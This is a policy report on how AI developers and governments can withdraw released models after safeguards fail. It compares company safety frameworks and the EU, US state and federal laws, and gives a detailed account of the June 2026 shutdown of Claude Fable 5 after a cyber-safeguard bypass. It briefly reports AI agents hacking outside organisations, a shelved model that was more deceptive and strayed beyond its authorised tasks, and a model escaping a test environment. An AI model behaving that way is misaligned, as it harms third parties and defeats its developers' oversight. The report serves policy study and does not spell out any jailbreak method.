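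xAI's withdrawal clause covers failed safeguards, because it applies whatever the cause of the danger. However, it takes effect only when a catastrophe is expected. A universal jailbreak that anyone could use, but that nobody was known to be using for an attack, might not trigger it. The clause also hasn't made xAI's safeguards strong, as FAR.AI's $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 showed.

Microsoft's 2025 framework has a broader clause. If Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its mitigations are good enough. The clause doesn't distinguish new dangers from failed safeguards, so an unfixable jailbreak seems to qualify. It is less clear whether "pause deployment" means taking down a model that customers already use or only stopping further releases.

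Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers safeguards after release but does not require withdrawal. A corporate governance body must approve a safety case before the company makes a dangerous model generally available. After release, Google DeepMind updates the safety case as red-teamers find problems and its understanding of the threats changes, and it may also update the safeguards. But the framework does not specify what the company should do if an updated safety case no longer supports keeping the model available.

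In their 2025 frameworks, Meta and Amazon focused on the decision to release a model. Meta promised not to release a model in its high-risk category until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing any model in its critical category. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded its critical thresholds unless the model had appropriate safeguards. Meta had a practical reason to focus on release, because it published the weights of its main models at the time, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded.

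The table compares each framework's provisions for safeguard failures on released models. A dash means the framework's main rules do not address the point.

| Framework | Trigger for failed safeguards | Action | Who decides | Deadline | Public notice | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025, replaced) | Anthropic can't meet the ASL-3 standard | Interim measures, then "de-deploy" and replace | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Promptly" | — | When Anthropic can meet the standard |
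| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | None | Assess and report the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Next Risk Report | Yes, with redactions | — |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (2025) | None in its capability rules | — | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | — | — | — |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Safety incidents; conditions recorded at release | "Mitigate and contain" incidents | Incident response teams | Legal reporting deadlines only | Reports to authorities where the law requires | — |
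| xAI (2025) | Running the system makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Temporary full shutdown | xAI | — | — | When xAI has a more targeted response |
| Microsoft (2025) | A risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Pause deployment | Senior executives | — | — | When mitigations meet the risk |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Review of the safety case | May update safeguards | Corporate governance body | — | — | — |
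| Meta and Amazon (2025) | None; conditions apply to release | — | — | — | — | — |

The most important gap is the lack of deadlines. Even xAI and Microsoft, which promise to stop in some circumstances, do not say how long they may spend trying other fixes first. A developer could keep a model online for months while working on a repair without breaking its commitments. State and European laws make some of these frameworks enforceable, but only as written.

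### Models that companies held back

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a release on safety grounds. Both decisions concerned models that the public did not yet have.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The problem was therefore the model's behaviour rather than a jailbreak or a weak classifier. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

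Anthropic's decision is closer to safeguard failure, but it is easily confused with other delays announced at the same time. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The main news was that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

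Anthropic had already begun a separate delay over misuse, pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He described the delays as costly.

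Both companies were thus willing to give up sales for safety, at least for a while, and nothing in Anthropic's written policy appears to have forced it to. This is some evidence that a developer can act responsibly without a binding trigger. Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, and a company that postpones a new model keeps the income from its old ones, so investors could react differently if it withdrew its best-selling model.

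At the time of its pause, Anthropic found its classifiers inadequate for new models but continued to sell existing models that depend on classifiers. This is consistent if more capable models need stronger protection, as its policy has always required. But a discovery that classifiers are weaker than expected could also undermine the case for a model released months earlier. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic would have had to restrict that model if it could no longer show that the safeguards met the standard. Under version 3.4, it has to explain in its next Risk Report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

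## Can governments order a model off the market?

The European Union can require a developer to take an AI model off its market, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The United States appears to have no federal statute that grants a similar power. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't allow either state to order a withdrawal.

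### The EU's power over released models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks and assistance with biological weapons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, so the Commission could request it without evaluating the model first. A court would probably still ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

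The Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall, but it defines these terms for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system stops further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses and others using it, or disabling it for them. Ending everyone's access to a chatbot model is therefore closer to a recall in EU terms, though most people would call it a withdrawal.

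The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot turn a model off itself, so it depends on the fine to make the provider act.

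*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model if a company's documents do not settle whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to demand access that can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can see. The European Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the testers do. With this access, the AI Office could compare a jailbroken model with an unprotected one.

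The same regulation lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. The ordinary procedure for a fine gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, which is too long to wait during a fast-moving cyberattack.

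This faster route is legally uncertain for two reasons. The Commission would have to argue that the provider had failed in its duty to reduce the risk, because a jailbreak is not in itself an infringement. A provider could also argue that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not grant. The regulation relies on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market.

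Timing also limits what the EU can do. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. These models include Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement began, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). They delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, until August 2028. The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products that a developer builds on its own model. The office can therefore deal with both a model and a chatbot the developer runs on it.

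### What the Code of Practice asks when safeguards weaken

The Act does not describe what a provider should do when a safeguard fails. A voluntary code partly covers this. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

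Under a commitment in the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company may keep offering a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again.

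Anthropic dropped the de-deploy rule from its own policy in February 2026, but it still has a withdrawal commitment through the Code. That commitment is weaker than the old rule in some ways, because Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, and "as necessary" leaves it room to try other remedies. Neither sets a deadline in days, but the Code's commitment covers cyberattacks, which the old rule did not.

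One jailbreak would not normally trigger the commitment. The Code calls for a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", so a company should already have planned for some bypasses when it judged the risk acceptable. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking, but they need not be unbreakable. A bypass matters under the Code if it is worse than the margin allowed for.

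A signatory to the Code must also reassess its framework if it has reason to believe that its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Before releasing a model, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise to record such conditions follows the Code almost word for word. Anthropic is a signatory, so it must give the AI Office the same information, though the public may never see it.

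The Code also generally requires signatories to let independent evaluators test their most capable released model for free, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators with this access could check a company's claim that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

### Has the EU used its powers?

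The European Commission does not appear to have required any developer to withdraw a model by early December 2026. In its enforcement guidance, the Commission calls informal compliance talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The AI Office did start using the milder powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received one. On 11 September, after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside systems, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or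 even recall models. Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. A jailbreak of a released model should be an easier case, because the model is already on the EU market.

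The AI Office may still learn of a problem late. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The article also reports that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The definition also depends on harm, so a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone probably doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is.

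Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Judging whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawal takes expertise that AI companies pay highly for.

### California and New York

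California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies most heavily to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
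|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Express power to require withdrawal | Yes | No | No |

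California has some indirect leverage because companies must follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks a promise in its framework to shut down a model in certain circumstances, but has nothing to enforce if the framework contains no such promise. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by firmly promising to withdraw a model than by making no promise.

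Many jailbreaks would not have to be reported under SB 53. The law's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that a tester had found but nobody had used.

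New York came closer to a rule on withdrawal. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that kept offering a model after its safeguards failed might well have broken that rule. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

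### Federal law

Several federal agencies can recall products that contain AI. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a car with dangerous driving software, and the Food and Drug Administration can do the same for a medical device. Neither power covers a general-purpose model offered over the internet.

The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to removing models. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. But the deletion was a remedy for deceiving customers, and a company that described its safeguards honestly and whose model was then jailbroken would not obviously have deceived anyone.

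Congress has little leverage over an individual case without a statute. Two House Democrats asked OpenAI about a July incident in which one of its agents breached another company. OpenAI replied that it was building automated shutdown for severe incidents but declined to hand over the logs, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). The EU, by contrast, can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a formal request for documents.

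President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the federal government a larger role in AI safety but left testing voluntary. An executive order can't give agencies powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. When the government acted against Fable 5 ten days after the order, it used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands.

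### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute finds many of the most serious jailbreaks but cannot order a company to do anything about them. In a 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the Code of Practice noted that the British institute did not "even have regulation to enforce". They still held it up as an example for the EU's AI Office because it had recruited so many leading experts. The EU may have the power to act but lack that expertise.

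China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise improve the model, and report the matter. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and cover political and other prohibited content as well as safety. They are an example of a suspension power built into ordinary AI regulation, though such a power can also serve censorship.

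### Proposals for a recall power

American legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. Companies that violated the ban would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

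In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive made a similar proposal for binding rules modelled on aviation (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Under these rules, a model that failed to meet high safety standards would have its release "blocked or reversed". Qualified third parties would test all models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment.

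Amodei had earlier favoured transparency laws, and Anthropic had supported both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He thought regulators in 2023 and 2024 could not yet tell what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. In his view, models like Mythos had since made the dangers clear enough to regulate.

Amodei's proposal is much more specific about blocking a release than about reversing one. Its list of proposed powers includes blocking and deterring deployment, but it mentions reversal only in the comparison with aircraft. A government would still need to know whether a jailbreak found six months after launch reopens the original assessment, and whether the model stays online in the meantime. To prevent abuse, Amodei wanted the power confined to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

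Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the CEO's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead. That suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can more easily afford strict testing. But a law binding every large developer would also address the collective action problem Anthropic cited when it weakened its own policy in February.

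By November, Amodei was proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is specifically about withdrawing a released model, and most concern how fast companies build new ones. But embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could be especially useful after a release, because they might learn of a failed safeguard before the company chose to disclose it.

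### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei compares AI to aviation, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, the best-known recent case, is a useful test of how well the comparison fits. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

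The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, first ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

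China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis to do the same. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested, without proving, that the two crashes might have a shared cause. American law lets the FAA issue an order immediately if it believes there is an emergency affecting air safety, and it did not have to show that Boeing or an airline had broken a rule.

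The planes stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA set conditions for each plane to carry passengers again. Airlines had to install software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. They also had to change some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Other regulators made their own decisions, and passenger flights in China did not resume until January 2023.

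Much of this applies to AI models. A design fault affects every aircraft of the same type, just as a jailbreak can work for every user of a model, so it makes sense to act on the whole fleet. Although the fault was largely in software, the FAA still required a tested fix before the planes returned. Quick fixes are also risky. In the months between the crashes, the FAA knew about the danger and had a repair on the way, but its temporary measure did not prevent the second crash. A developer would take a similar risk by keeping a model online with a partial patch during a redesign lasting months.

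The case also supports letting governments use the emergency power without finding anyone at fault. The EU's interim measures require signs of an infringement, so the Commission could lose time in an emergency arguing about whether the company broke the law. Article 93's test of what is "necessary and appropriate" is closer to the FAA's, but the Commission can fine a company for not complying only if it shows intention or negligence.

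The trigger for grounding a plane doesn't suit AI models well. A plane crash is public and investigators can recover the wreckage, but misuse of a model may leave no trace outside the developer's logs, and an attacker may not do the damage until months later. A rule for AI also shouldn't wait for two catastrophes with a shared cause. An AI regulator would have to act on test results, much as the FAA could have acted on its own estimate of future crashes.

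The FAA's conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service would be harder to apply to an AI model. Nobody was trying to defeat the repaired MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, so the FAA could define the fault, test the correction and reasonably expect it to last. But attackers look for ways around every new AI classifier. A regulator could require a developer to block the known jailbreak and show that the model withstands new attacks for a set period, but it could not certify that later attacks would fail. If it required that guarantee, the model might never return to the market.

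Grounding one type of aircraft also reliably removes the danger from that type, without making the other planes passengers switch to any less safe. Withdrawing an AI model may achieve less, since attackers can switch to another company's model.

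## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was taken offline in June 2026?

In June 2026, no American agency had emergency authority over AI models like the FAA's over aircraft. When officials decided that Claude Fable 5 should not stay on the market as it was, the Commerce Department used export controls. In response, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used these controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

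### The dispute over Mythos

Officials were already unhappy about who could use Anthropic's most capable models. In April the company gave 12 American companies access to the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. It then added about 40 more American companies. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked.

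Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over Mythos access around the beginning of June. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was therefore considering controls before anyone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and its concern then was which organisations had Mythos.

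Anthropic's relations with the government were also poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The Pentagon did so because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it challenged the label in court. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the events of June.

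On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. But a full 30-day review starting the day Trump signed the order would have lasted into July, and Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch.

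### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way past its cyber safeguards. It is unclear whether they tested it on their own initiative. According to Nolan, Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. With the bypass, Fable 5 identified some of these flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

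Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks endanger banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

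At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they said is not public, so officials may have had information beyond Amazon's report.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

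Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It also had to bar its own foreign employees. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, but Anthropic's older models kept running.

Anthropic could act this quickly because it controls access to the model and did not need customers to return or delete anything. Under the order, the company also did not have to judge which users or requests were dangerous, which might have taken much longer.

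### Did officials first ask for a fix?

The administration says the order was a last resort. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, gave the fullest public account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

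A source at Anthropic described a much shorter warning, telling Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had insisted from the start that the bypass was "not a real issue" and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

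These accounts leave little doubt that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they ordered the restrictions, and that Anthropic did not agree. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or had a realistic chance to do so, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

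If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the demand to fix the model or remove it was in practice a demand to remove it, because Anthropic had expected a proper repair to take at least a day.

Anthropic knew about the bypass before the deadline, though it is unclear for how long. It could have offered to send a wider range of coding requests to a weaker model while it worked on fixing the bypass. None of the published accounts of that Friday includes such an offer, or a government request for one.

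### Why the government used an export rule

Export law allowed the administration to act immediately. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that a particular export now requires a licence, without first publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and the equipment for making them to China.

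The letter could also affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it would cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

Because the rule works by nationality, it is poorly suited to dealing with a failed safeguard. The order restricted only foreigners, although a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. It also barred a British hospital that wanted help with its software. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied while leaving the bypass open to every American user.

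The bypass alone also doesn't easily explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. Restricting Mythos 5 makes more sense as a response to the earlier worry about which foreign organisations had it. The order seems to have combined that worry with the new one about Fable 5.

### The legal doubts

Lutnick cited a regulation on technology for military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and he did not identify the military-intelligence use that concerned him. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd. Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

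It is also doubtful that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5. A rule on weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly affect the public. Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

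An output might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a restricted item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. This theory most closely matches the danger officials described. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of output, and most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

For the order to cover ordinary users, the government needed to control access to the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 it said that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

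Commerce could reply that access can lead to a transfer of technology through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that for ordinary software, the deemed export rule covers only the source code, the version programmers write, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct it from the version a computer runs.

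Legal opinion became less favourable to the government after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The day before, when Rozenshtein could only guess at the legal basis, he had called the authority "plausible". After publication, former Commerce Department adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins said the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. (An API lets other software use the model directly.) Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

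A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had complied throughout. This was understandable given the threat of criminal penalties, but it meant that a government could take a model offline with an order whose legality nobody had tested.

Four House members from both parties also asked for an explanation, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

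### The government's case

The government never published a technical account of the danger, so its case is known only from short letters, remarks by officials and one hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee in July. When pressed about Jassy, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He confirmed that there had been no review by other departments and said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

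Sacks gave a more specific reason, saying the bypass broke through the guardrails that separated the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the government wasn't restricting other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. Any future model that did would have to go through the administration before release.

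The best argument for intervention relies on Anthropic's own judgment that the model was too dangerous to offer the public without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of foreseeable security risk that would justify government action against other technologies. By this reasoning, a government could act before an attack occurred.

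But the argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked, and there is little public evidence of a serious breach. Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses frontier models, but according to Anthropic, researchers there found even the original safeguards extremely strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency caused by weak safeguards. The centre's findings might settle this, but officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

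The government would have had a stronger case for the order if attackers had already been using the bypass. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Without evidence, the suspicion adds little to the government's case.

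Some critics suspected a political motive. The Democratic senator Mark Warner said the administration had weakened other export controls while making "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", according to CyberScoop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Hostility may have made officials less patient, but it does not fully explain their actions, since they lifted the controls within three weeks and also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model.

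### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor and said it had only intruded into Fable 5's safety margin.

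This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on a harder target that Opus 4.8 could not handle. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in the report.

Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed somewhat. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and called the disclosed results benign or minor. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced the exploit demonstration. This doesn't change the conclusion much if weaker models can do the same, but officials deciding how urgent the bypass was would have had good reason to ask about the exploit first.

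Anthropic's other main argument was that if a narrow potential jailbreak were enough to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", no leading developer could release a new model. That follows if the standard is that a model must have no jailbreaks, since no leading model is known to meet that standard. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

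The argument is less convincing if, as the official told Axios, the standard applied only to models as capable as Mythos. Older and weaker models could then stay on the market despite their jailbreaks. The standard would still have blocked the most capable new models, but a government that considered their cyber abilities exceptionally dangerous might accept that.

Anthropic's safety framework set no threshold for cyberattacks, so neither side could use it to settle the argument. Anthropic defended the release as consistent with its launch claims, which allowed for some jailbreaks, while officials applied their own unpublished standard. Anthropic later acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It then drafted a severity scale that would have focused the argument on how much the bypass added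 to existing tools, but the two sides disagreed about how much that was.

### What security experts thought

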